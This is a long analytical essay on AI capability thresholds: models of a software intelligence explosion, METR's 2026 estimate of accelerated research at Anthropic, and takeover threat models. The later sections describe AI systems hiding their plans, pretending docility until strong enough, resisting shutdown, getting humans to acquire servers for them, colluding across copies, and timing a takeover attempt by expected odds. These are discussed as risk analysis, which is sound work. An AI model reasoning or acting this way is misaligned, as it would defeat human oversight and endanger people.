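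We can't tell from the present scores how close such an improvement is. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but a score of zero could mean that the ability is about to improve rapidly or that it is hardly improving. GPT-5.6 Sol also never succeeded on Zero Energy, and the next generation always did. A finer measure, such as expert ratings of the rejected designs from each generation of models, would help to show whether the ability is improving.

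## Is there a level at which AI research by AI feeds on itself?

AI research includes writing code, designing tests of AI, planning experiments and interpreting the results. As models get better at this work, they help build better models, which may do the work better still. If the effect were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even without more researchers or computers. Researchers call this a *software intelligence explosion*.

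I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing on early computers, gave the classic argument in 1965. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

The argument needs less than Good assumed, because a machine that was useless at poetry and politics could still start the process if it were good enough at AI research. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) includes a section on the minimal conditions for an explosion. The paper treats the main unknown as the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much further an agent's cognition improves when the agent uses it to improve itself.

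### The multiplication factor

The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the crucial assumption the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount, it can design systems that are more intelligent than the other's by the same amount. If this is true and people build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, that AI can build one that is better by the same margin, and so on without end. If each gain is instead k times as large as the one before, the gains add up in the same way as the ideas in Turing's atomic pile. When k is less than 1, the total is 1 / (1 − k) times the first gain. With a k of 0.99, the total is 100 times the first gain, so an AI could change the world without reaching the threshold of k = 1, from which point the total has no limit.

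Yudkowsky illustrates k with the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on December 2, 1942. In the pile, k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. At first, each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

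About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the pile's chain reaction could not have kept going without them. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. In AI, a round might be a training run that lasts months, or a change to an AI's working instructions that takes seconds.

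Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, and points out that uranium doesn't try to push the control rod back out. The paper describes three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain takes exponentially more thinking, so a million copies of von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over the work of an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up over years.
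- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and improves vastly before anyone needs to build a new chip factory.

The extreme form of the fizzle now looks wrong. It assumed that the easy discoveries had run out, so even a brilliant AI would do little of interest, but AI has since solved dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics. Deciding between the other cases requires a way to measure improvement. Intelligence has no natural units, so k has no definite value on that scale. Economists have therefore used something they can estimate instead, such as how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power.

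### A model of the feedback loop

Let R be all the AI research done so far, and let S be the quality of AI software, measured by the work it does per unit of computing power. In the standard model,

S = Rʳ

The exponent r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. r is low if good ideas quickly become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that the speed of research is proportional to S.

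Each doubling of R takes twice as much research as the one before. But software is 2ʳ times as good as it was for the previous doubling, so the research goes 2ʳ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 / 2ʳ, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.87 when r is 1.2 and 1.15 when r is 0.8. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Improvement in software |
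|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 4,096 times |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 1,024 times |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years | 256 times |

The threshold in this model, r = 1, is in the growth rate rather than in ability, so no new skill appears when r passes 1. An observer who saw the second doubling take 10.4 months instead of 13.8 might attribute the difference to luck. The gap becomes enormous only after many rounds. Taken literally, r = 1.2 leads to infinitely many doublings within eight years, which is physically impossible, so the model can describe only the early part of an explosion.

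The exponent also mostly describes the field of AI research, because it depends on how quickly researchers use up the good ideas. An AI doesn't raise r just by getting smarter. But its cognitive level still matters, because the loop works only if AI can do the research.

### How much of the research can AI do?

As in other work, the tasks that AI leaves to people limit how fast research can go. If AI can do 90% of the work, the speed-up is at most tenfold. If it can do less than 50%, even unlimited AI labour can't double the speed, whatever the value of r.

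These limits assume that doing more of one task never makes up for doing less of another. In practice, a laboratory might run many more cheap experiments to compensate for poor judgment about which ones to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a more general limit. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the greatest possible speed-up is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

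Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0, tasks can't replace each other at all, which gives the limits above. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61, taken from an economic model of automation.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks can't stand in for one another | Limit if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

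The right-hand limits are so high that computing power would run out long before research reached them. They show that a few tasks only people can do need not slow research much if there is some way to work around those tasks. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, and Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83.

Whether the limit rises suddenly depends on how difficulty is distributed among the remaining tasks. Tadepalli measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, and assumes that very long tasks become rarer in a regular way. On that assumption, METR's set of test tasks implies that each doubling of an AI's time horizon lets it do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. An AI that starts at half of all research work would reach 80%, 92% and then 97% over three doublings. If tasks can't stand in for one another, the limit on the speedup would rise from 2 times to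 5, 12 and then 30 times.

That is fast but regular growth, with no single task that holds back everything else until it is automated. The estimate comes from 96 tasks for which human completion times were available, and those tasks may differ a lot from choosing a research direction. If most of the remaining work depends on one ability that AI lacks, such as judgment, the limit could stay where it is for years and then rise abruptly. In that case, crossing a threshold in cognitive level could sharply change the pace of research.

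### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI can do all AI research and ask whether progress would then accelerate. Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed it with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Tadepalli compares their estimates of r with those of Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

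| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in different fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

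Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges also include values below 1. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4 times a year. Measured in doublings per year, the first rate is 1.07 times the second, so r is 1.07. At that value, each doubling of research would take about 95% as long as the one before, so an explosion would start very slowly.

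Tadepalli also argues that a single r is not enough, because it treats many copies of a weak AI as equivalent to a few copies of a strong one, and no number of first-year students could replace a leading researcher. The paper therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do in the paper's model, from *efficiency*, the amount of that work AI does per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

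Efficiency gains add AI labour to research, much as population growth adds human researchers. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do theirs. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of task, but the same computers have to cover all of them, so there is less AI labour for each.

Tadepalli finds that capability has been improving about 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, and efficiency about 1.07 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. An explosion follows in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't.

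Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. The figure depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and sources differ on that rate by a factor of about ten. An explosion never happens in the fifth of draws where efficiency improves slowest, and happens 85% of the time in the fifth where it improves fastest. The two growth rates also cover different periods.

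The model leaves out at least two things that could change the answer. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model can't represent an explosion that depends on superhuman judgment. It also doesn't include the computing power that experiments need.

### Computing power and slow experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI this usually means training models. A company with a million AIs doing research and a fixed number of computers might have far more ideas than it could test.

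One common assumption is that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. Ten times the labour with the same computing power then gives only about three times the output. In the model above, research speed would be proportional to the square root of S, and each doubling would take 2 / 2^(r/2) times as long as the last. This raises the threshold from r = 1 to r = 2. An r of 1.2, which looked explosive under the lower threshold, would make each doubling take about 32% longer than the last.

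Estimates of r from past data may also be too high. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains with the growth in staff alone, but companies were also buying more computers in those years. Some of the progress that Tadepalli attributes to researchers probably came from the extra experiments those computers made possible.

But better software might loosen the constraint. If an improved algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. The number of experiments would then grow in proportion to S, as AI labour does, and the threshold would return to r = 1. This works only if experiments on small models are a good guide to large ones. Some of the most important past innovations gave much of their benefit at large scale, and a laboratory that tested only small models might miss such an innovation.

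Experiments also take time. Suppose a new model takes three months of research followed by three months of training. Even instant research would only double the pace if training still took three months. Longer rounds of improvement also slow compounding. If each round's gain is 10% larger than the last, the gain per round doubles in about seven rounds. That takes more than two years if each round lasts four months, but only about seven weeks if each lasts a week. How fast an explosion could be therefore depends heavily on improvements that don't require a new training run, such as better tools for an existing model.

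Limited computing power seems more likely to slow an intelligence explosion than to prevent one. How much it would slow one depends on how well researchers can substitute thought for experiments. The best evidence on that comes from companies whose AI already does much of the research.

### Has AI research sped up?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

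METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

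METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors also contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

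Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report and said this was to avoid helping competitors. As a result, outsiders can't check much of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. The public index is good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but the estimate of how much of the speedup is due to AI rests mainly on METR's judgment.

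#### How much extra labour does a doubling need?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the supply of research labour by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power isn't growing any faster, better algorithms have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total.
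2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. This confirms the figure only weakly, because people are poor judges of their own speed and the calculation depends on a simple formula. The calculation also starts from the full doubling, whereas METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI.

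Cotra's third step helps to distinguish a single boost from a process that feeds on itself. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast overnight and then never improved the work further, while other research effort kept growing 2.4-fold a year. In the simple model, software would at first improve at ten times its old rate, but as ideas got harder to find, this would fall to 1.6 times the old rate after one year and 1.2 times after two. A pace that stays doubled for a year therefore suggests AI's contribution grew during that year.

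#### Google's assessment

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company and concludes that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

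The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI can do much of that work without speeding up the whole process if people still have to make the slow decisions. The interview also came after the report, and executives have commercial reasons to make their company's progress sound exciting.

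Google's finding and METR's may both be right. Anthropic's models had been improving more slowly than the industry's best, so Anthropic had more room to speed up, and it may have let AI take over more of its research. A modest difference in automation can also matter a lot if tasks can't substitute for one another. In that case, a company whose AI can do 60% of the work can go at most 2.5 times as fast, while one whose AI can do 80% can go up to five times as fast.

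#### A threshold in company policy

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra, a company crosses it when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation plausibly caused the speedup. Anthropic told investors shortly before METR's report that it might be about to cross the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already had.

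In August, Anthropic said in a public document that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

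The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Measuring a growth rate takes months of data, so a company could be well past such a threshold before anyone could confirm it.

### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

METR's report surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. The AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research by AI leads quickly to superintelligence, changed its forecast the most.

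Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of their scenario. They now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as existing, roughly, when a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before METR's report, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

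They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several methods produced these dates:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
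| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most of them rely on data from one company and several on the same acceleration. The full model is the least convincing. Before the report, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. A fit this poor may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Keeping only the rare runs that match the measurement doesn't show which, and it keeps the wrong runs if the true speed-up is 1.3.

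Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but draws a weaker conclusion about whether an explosion would follow. Davidson splits the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if the three effects multiply to more than 1. For example, if AI that is 1% better supplies 2% more labour, 1% more labour yields 0.5% more research, and 1% more research makes AI 0.8% better, the product is 0.8 and progress slows.

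Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence about the first link, since a moderate rise in ability brought a large rise in useful labour. The report is weaker evidence about the second link. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while its computing power grew no faster than before, which suggests that extra labour can help even without extra experiments. But a shortage of experiments could slow research later, when AI labour is much more plentiful. Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable", but expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without one.

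Davidson's position fits the evidence better than a confident forecast of an explosion. The companies' figures suggest that the loop is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but they all come from a period when laboratories were still adding computers. They can't show whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of computers stayed fixed, which is what r above 1 means. A laboratory could test this on a small scale by giving AI systems a fixed amount of computing power for research and seeing whether successive improvements came faster or slower.

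## Is there a level at which an AI could take over?

Faster AI research could raise AI's cognitive level quickly, but how much power that would bring is a separate question. Takeover potential, the chance that an attempt to seize control would succeed, may have a threshold even if all of an AI's abilities improve smoothly. A takeover requires several things to go right at once, and an attempt that nearly succeeds gains very little. An AI that weighed its chances would also not try until success was likely.

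### Five requirements

Suppose an AI has to meet five requirements to take over: hide its plans, stop people from shutting it down, get money and equipment, recruit human helpers, and overcome anyone who resists. As the AI improves, its chance of meeting each requirement rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If the requirements are independent, its chance of meeting all five is the fifth power of its chance of meeting one. The table compares this with cases where the requirements affect one another.

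| Chance of meeting each requirement | Takeover: independent | Takeover: linked half the time | Takeover: always linked | Takeover: failures overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 27% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 8% | 34% | 60% | 0% |
| 70% | 17% | 43% | 70% | 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 56% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 75% | 90% | 50% |

In the independent case, the chance of meeting each requirement less than doubles, but the chance of a takeover rises nineteenfold, from 3% to 59%.

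In reality, the requirements would probably share causes. An alert government would make all five harder to meet, and careless computer security would make several of them easier. If the five are always met or missed together, takeover potential rises no faster than the chance of meeting any single one. If a shared cause decides all five half the time, the curve falls between that case and full independence. Such links flatten the curve but also raise it. At the lowest level in the table, a shared cause that decides all five half the time raises the chance of a takeover from 3% to 27%, so a fairly weak AI could be much more dangerous than the figures for independent requirements suggest.

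Requirements can also conflict. For example, an AI that buys a lot of equipment is easier to notice. The threshold is sharpest in the most extreme conflict, where failures at different requirements happen in the same attempt as rarely as possible. If the AI has a 20% chance of failing at each of the five requirements, those chances add up to 100%, so it never succeeds. If each chance is 10%, they add up to 50%, so it succeeds half the time.

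The result is so steep because meeting most of the requirements isn't enough. An AI that meets four requirements and then loses its servers has gained nothing and has shown people what to guard against, whereas a company that wins a tenth of a market still earns money from it. A few outcomes fall in between, such as an AI surviving on hidden computers or bargaining for concessions.

### When would an AI try?

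An AI that could estimate its chances of taking over would compare trying with continuing to cooperate. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 40 and a failed attempt at 0. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 40%. If a takeover has five independent requirements, the AI reaches 40% when its chance of meeting each one is about 83%. At 80% for each, its overall chance is only about 33% and it would still cooperate, so a small improvement could turn an AI that had never caused trouble into one that tried to take over.

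The point at which an AI would act depends heavily on what it expects from waiting. If it expected its developer to replace it soon, it might value cooperation at only 5. It would then attempt a takeover with a 5% chance of success, and people would probably see many failed attempts before a successful one. An AI that expected to become stronger would wait for odds better than 40%.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution. People who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks, then start fighting quickly once they see a chance to join together and win. Karnofsky expects some scattered incidents of AI misbehaviour before a serious attempt, but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. The comparison assumes that AIs want to take over and are good at judging their chances. Overconfident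 AIs would reveal themselves earlier.

### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He doesn't try to say how intelligent an AI would have to be to gain one. If we somehow knew that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he points out, we would still have no idea what it could do. He lists six strategically important tasks instead, and says that an AI that is good enough at one of them has a *superpower*:

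- Intelligence amplification: improving its own intelligence.
- Strategizing: planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents.
- Social manipulation: persuading people and organisations to help it.
- Hacking: breaking into computer systems to get money, computing power or control of equipment.
- Technology research: inventing weapons, surveillance systems and other advanced technology.
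- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on influence and resources.

Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world, so only one agent at a time can have any particular superpower. Current models can break into a hardened simulated network every time they try, but that isn't enough for a hacking superpower, because defenders can use similar models.

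Bostrom thinks one superpower could lead to the others. An AI that was extremely good at improving itself could add social skills it lacked, and one that was a brilliant strategist could get people to improve it. This resembles a missing-piece argument in which any of several abilities could be the missing piece. He imagines an AI that improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be docile, and acts openly only when it no longer needs to hide.

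A project's lead over its rivals can grow even if no project advances suddenly. Bostrom gives the example of a project with a six-month lead over the next. Each project's AI takes nine months to go from the human level to driving most of its own improvement, which speeds up its progress, and three more months to become far superhuman. The leader's AI therefore becomes far superhuman three months before the rival's AI starts driving most of its own improvement.

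*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on this part of the book, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom says a superintelligent AI might compare with a human as a human does with a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant compared with a mouse. An elephant's brain is far larger and more complex than a mouse's, but elephants don't rule mice. The objection shows that power doesn't follow from intelligence alone. It is weaker against Bostrom's list than against a general claim about intelligence, because an AI with all six superpowers would be powerful by definition, but it remains an open question whether greater intelligence would bring those superpowers.

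An agent might also have a decisive advantage and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for about four years and did not conquer the world. Doing so would have caused enormous human and political harm. Members of a group that seizes power also have to worry that a smaller group among them will then seize it from the rest. Bostrom argues that a single AI would not have this problem. It is less clear whether many copies of an AI would, because copies with different tasks and information might not behave as one agent.

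### A threshold for an agent without rivals

Bostrom also describes a *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*, which applies to an agent with no intelligent opponents. A *singleton* is his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and it is *wise* if it is patient and careful about anything that could destroy it. A wise singleton is above the threshold if its abilities would eventually let it settle and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe.

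An agent far below this threshold soon dies out. Closer to it, whether the agent dies out or grows depends on luck. Above it, the agent almost certainly keeps gaining ability, since it can develop whatever it lacks and nobody is trying to stop it. Starting further above the threshold makes little difference in the end.

The threshold is probably low. Bostrom argues that present-day humanity would be above it if people acted together and were patient enough to delay dangerous technologies until they could handle them. He suggests that humans may already have been above it 20,000 years ago, when they had fire, stone axes and bone tools.

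Bostrom's test assumes that the AI is unopposed, so an AI that passes it might still fail to take over if people resisted. The governments of several large countries could probably pass the test if they had the planet to themselves, but none of them controls the world, because the others would resist. An AI above the threshold could likewise lose its computers the first time it alarmed its developer. Even if an AI doubled its resources every year, they would shrink if people found and removed more than half of them each year.

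Bostrom agrees that an AI's effective power depends on its competitors. When an AI has opponents, the level that matters is their combined strength, and the outcome of a long contest can change sharply as the AI's strength passes that level. The sustainability threshold is more relevant to what would happen after a takeover. A winner without rivals would need no further luck to keep growing, which is one reason a takeover would be so hard to reverse.

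### Would human-level AI be enough?

Bostrom's scenario involves an AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky argues that AIs about as capable as humans could also take over if there were enough of them. Training such an AI would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer could run a huge number of copies on the same computers. Using a 2020s forecast by Ajeya Cotra and assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036, Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, each running for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

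The estimated number of copies depends on how much computing power the training takes. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a human-level model took 10²⁶, and needed 200 billion operations per word and ten words a second to work at human speed, the same computing power would run about 1.6 million copies for a year. That is as many workers as a very large company employs, but far fewer than the human population. The number might be much higher if the developer ran the model on more computers than it used for training. Still, an AI that arrives earlier and needs less training would start with fewer copies.

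Karnofsky's argument doesn't require a jump in cognition, because the number of AIs can grow smoothly. The AIs would have to protect themselves from shutdown, though. Karnofsky expects them to need at least one "headquarters", meaning property where they can safely run servers and factories. They might get human allies to buy it for them, or pretend to work for a company while using its servers for their own purposes.

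Many companies and governments would have AI by then, but Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among them wouldn't help if the AIs on all sides worked together toward goals that people don't have. Copies of one model might do this fairly easily. Models from rival companies would have to find out secretly that they had the same goals, and any one of them could warn people. The forum post *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* also tentatively objects that the scenario leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of real events.

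### Separate levels for intelligence, knowledge and control

If copies and property matter as much as Karnofsky thinks, intelligence is only one of the things that need a threshold. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives intelligence, knowledge and control a critical level each. Knowledge here means what the AI can find out without experiments or break-ins, and control means the actions it is able and permitted to take. Luuk splits a fast catastrophe into six conditions:

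1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either already knows enough to cause a catastrophe or lacks some of the knowledge.
3. If it lacks knowledge, it acquires what it needs quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into enough control.
5. Enough knowledge and enough control together make it competent to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly misuses that competence.

"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk expects the third condition to fail when the AI has to make discoveries about the physical world, because experiments take months or years no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. The fourth condition fails if important actions need approval from several people or a physical key. Both conditions are most likely to hold in a purely digital attack, where an AI can test ideas at computer speed.

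To estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk simulated agents that search for useful ideas. An agent picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of all ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β) × r

When one idea in ten is useful, a smarter agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the smarter one makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. When one idea in a hundred is useful, it makes them 8.3 times as fast. The ratio can never exceed 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. In a simulated physical field, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to make every discovery, compared with 9.4 in a digital field where tests were a hundred times faster.

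The limit of 9 comes from the chosen values of β, so it isn't evidence of how far a real AI could outpace people. If people had a β of one in a million, the same formula would allow a nearly millionfold advantage. The simulation also makes tests equally slow for every agent, but a better scientist might design faster ones or learn more from existing data. The waiting time for experiments is a stronger point because it doesn't depend on the formula.

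Luuk also finds that required approvals slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital simulation, they cut the smarter agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But the ratio can shrink while the lead in time stays the same. If one agent needs a day for a task and another needs nine, a three-day approval raises their times to four days and twelve. The ratio falls from 9 to 3, but the faster agent still finishes eight days earlier.

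The six conditions describe only a fast catastrophe. An AI that prepared for years, as Karnofsky's AIs would, could still take over without meeting the speed condition. The separate levels are still useful in slow scenarios because they imply that the same model can have very different takeover potential in different jobs. A model that can only give advice has far less control than an identical copy that manages a company's servers, and its developer could give it that job without making it more intelligent.

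### Strategic skill

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes that people should watch above all for AI agents that are *strategically superhuman*, meaning better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. This requires the skills of top chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting what people and groups will do, persuading others, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over years while circumstances change.

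The post argues that AI agents pose no threat to humanity's survival until they are at least as good as people at strategy, and that they are likely to pose one soon after that. Other gaps matter less because an agent can get around them. For example, an AI that can't turn a Rubik's Cube can pay someone to do it. But an AI that is excellent at AI research might still be bad at dealing with people, since it could improve for a long time without interacting with any.

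One commenter imagines a small agent on a laptop that has good strategic judgement but hardly any money, and doubts that its existence would mean humanity had lost. The post's author replies that such an agent doesn't qualify, because strategic action depends on circumstances. To qualify, an agent needs the resources to rival the most capable human groups in practice.

That answer makes the definition more accurate but less useful for testing. If resources count, calling an agent strategically superhuman comes close to saying that it could take over, so a developer can't establish that an agent is strategically superhuman by testing the model alone. It would be more practical to measure strategic skill separately, for instance in long simulated negotiations, and then ask what an agent with that skill could do with the access it has.

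### The level moves

Another commenter on the same post calls the definition a "moving goalpost" because the best human groups will use AI too, so the standard will rise as AI improves and agents might never reach it. The author accepts that this could happen in principle, but expects AI agents to be able to use most of the tools people use.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun relies on a similar idea. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises of arguments about AI risk made in podcast interviews. One of LeCun's premises is that an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate its user will block the attempt, much as a spam filter blocks spam. Another is that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require flawless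 software and that people would get no second chance after a failure. Koçak and colleagues find that the two agree on the present state of the technology and the importance of avoiding extinction, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from mistakes.

The speed of progress matters because defenders usually have to rely on older AI. Suppose that an AI could take over if it were 20 points above its opponents on some scale, and that defenders use models a year behind the best. If AI improves by 10 points a year, the gap stays at 10 and the best model never gets far enough ahead, whatever level it reaches. If progress speeds up to 25 points a year, the gap grows to 25 and a takeover becomes possible. The danger in this example depends on how fast AI improves and how far behind defenders are, rather than on AI reaching a particular level.

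A commenter on the forum post *The problem* argues that if AIs roughly as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman AIs will arrive in a very different world. People could have used the earlier AIs to fix security flaws and study how to control stronger models. But the earlier AIs will help with defence only if they are on the human side. If they secretly shared the stronger AI's goals, the systems people relied on for protection would help it take over.

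### Power plants and chip factories

An AI also depends on a lot of human labour. People operate power plants, repair cables, mine metals and run the factories that make computer chips. An AI that killed or drove away these workers before robots could replace them would soon lose its electricity.

How long an AI could survive depends on what fails first. It could manage for years without a chip factory. If a tenth of its chips broke each year, it would still have more than half of them after six years. But it would need power and cooling every day, because a data centre stops working within hours of losing both its electricity and its backup supply.

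This is a strong reason to expect an AI to keep people alive at first, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. Human rulers don't run power plants themselves, and an AI that controlled a government or paid good wages could also have people do the work. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* describes a sequence in which people lose control first, and lose the resources they need to survive only after machines can replace their labour.

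As long as an AI depends on human workers, they have bargaining power because they could refuse to work. But they would have to know what was happening, agree and act together, and each of them would also depend on the electricity they were cutting off. An AI that could run its own supply chain would have much less to lose from an open attack, so the number of robots able to do industrial work is worth tracking separately from any measure of AI's cognitive level.

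### Do institutions set the pace?

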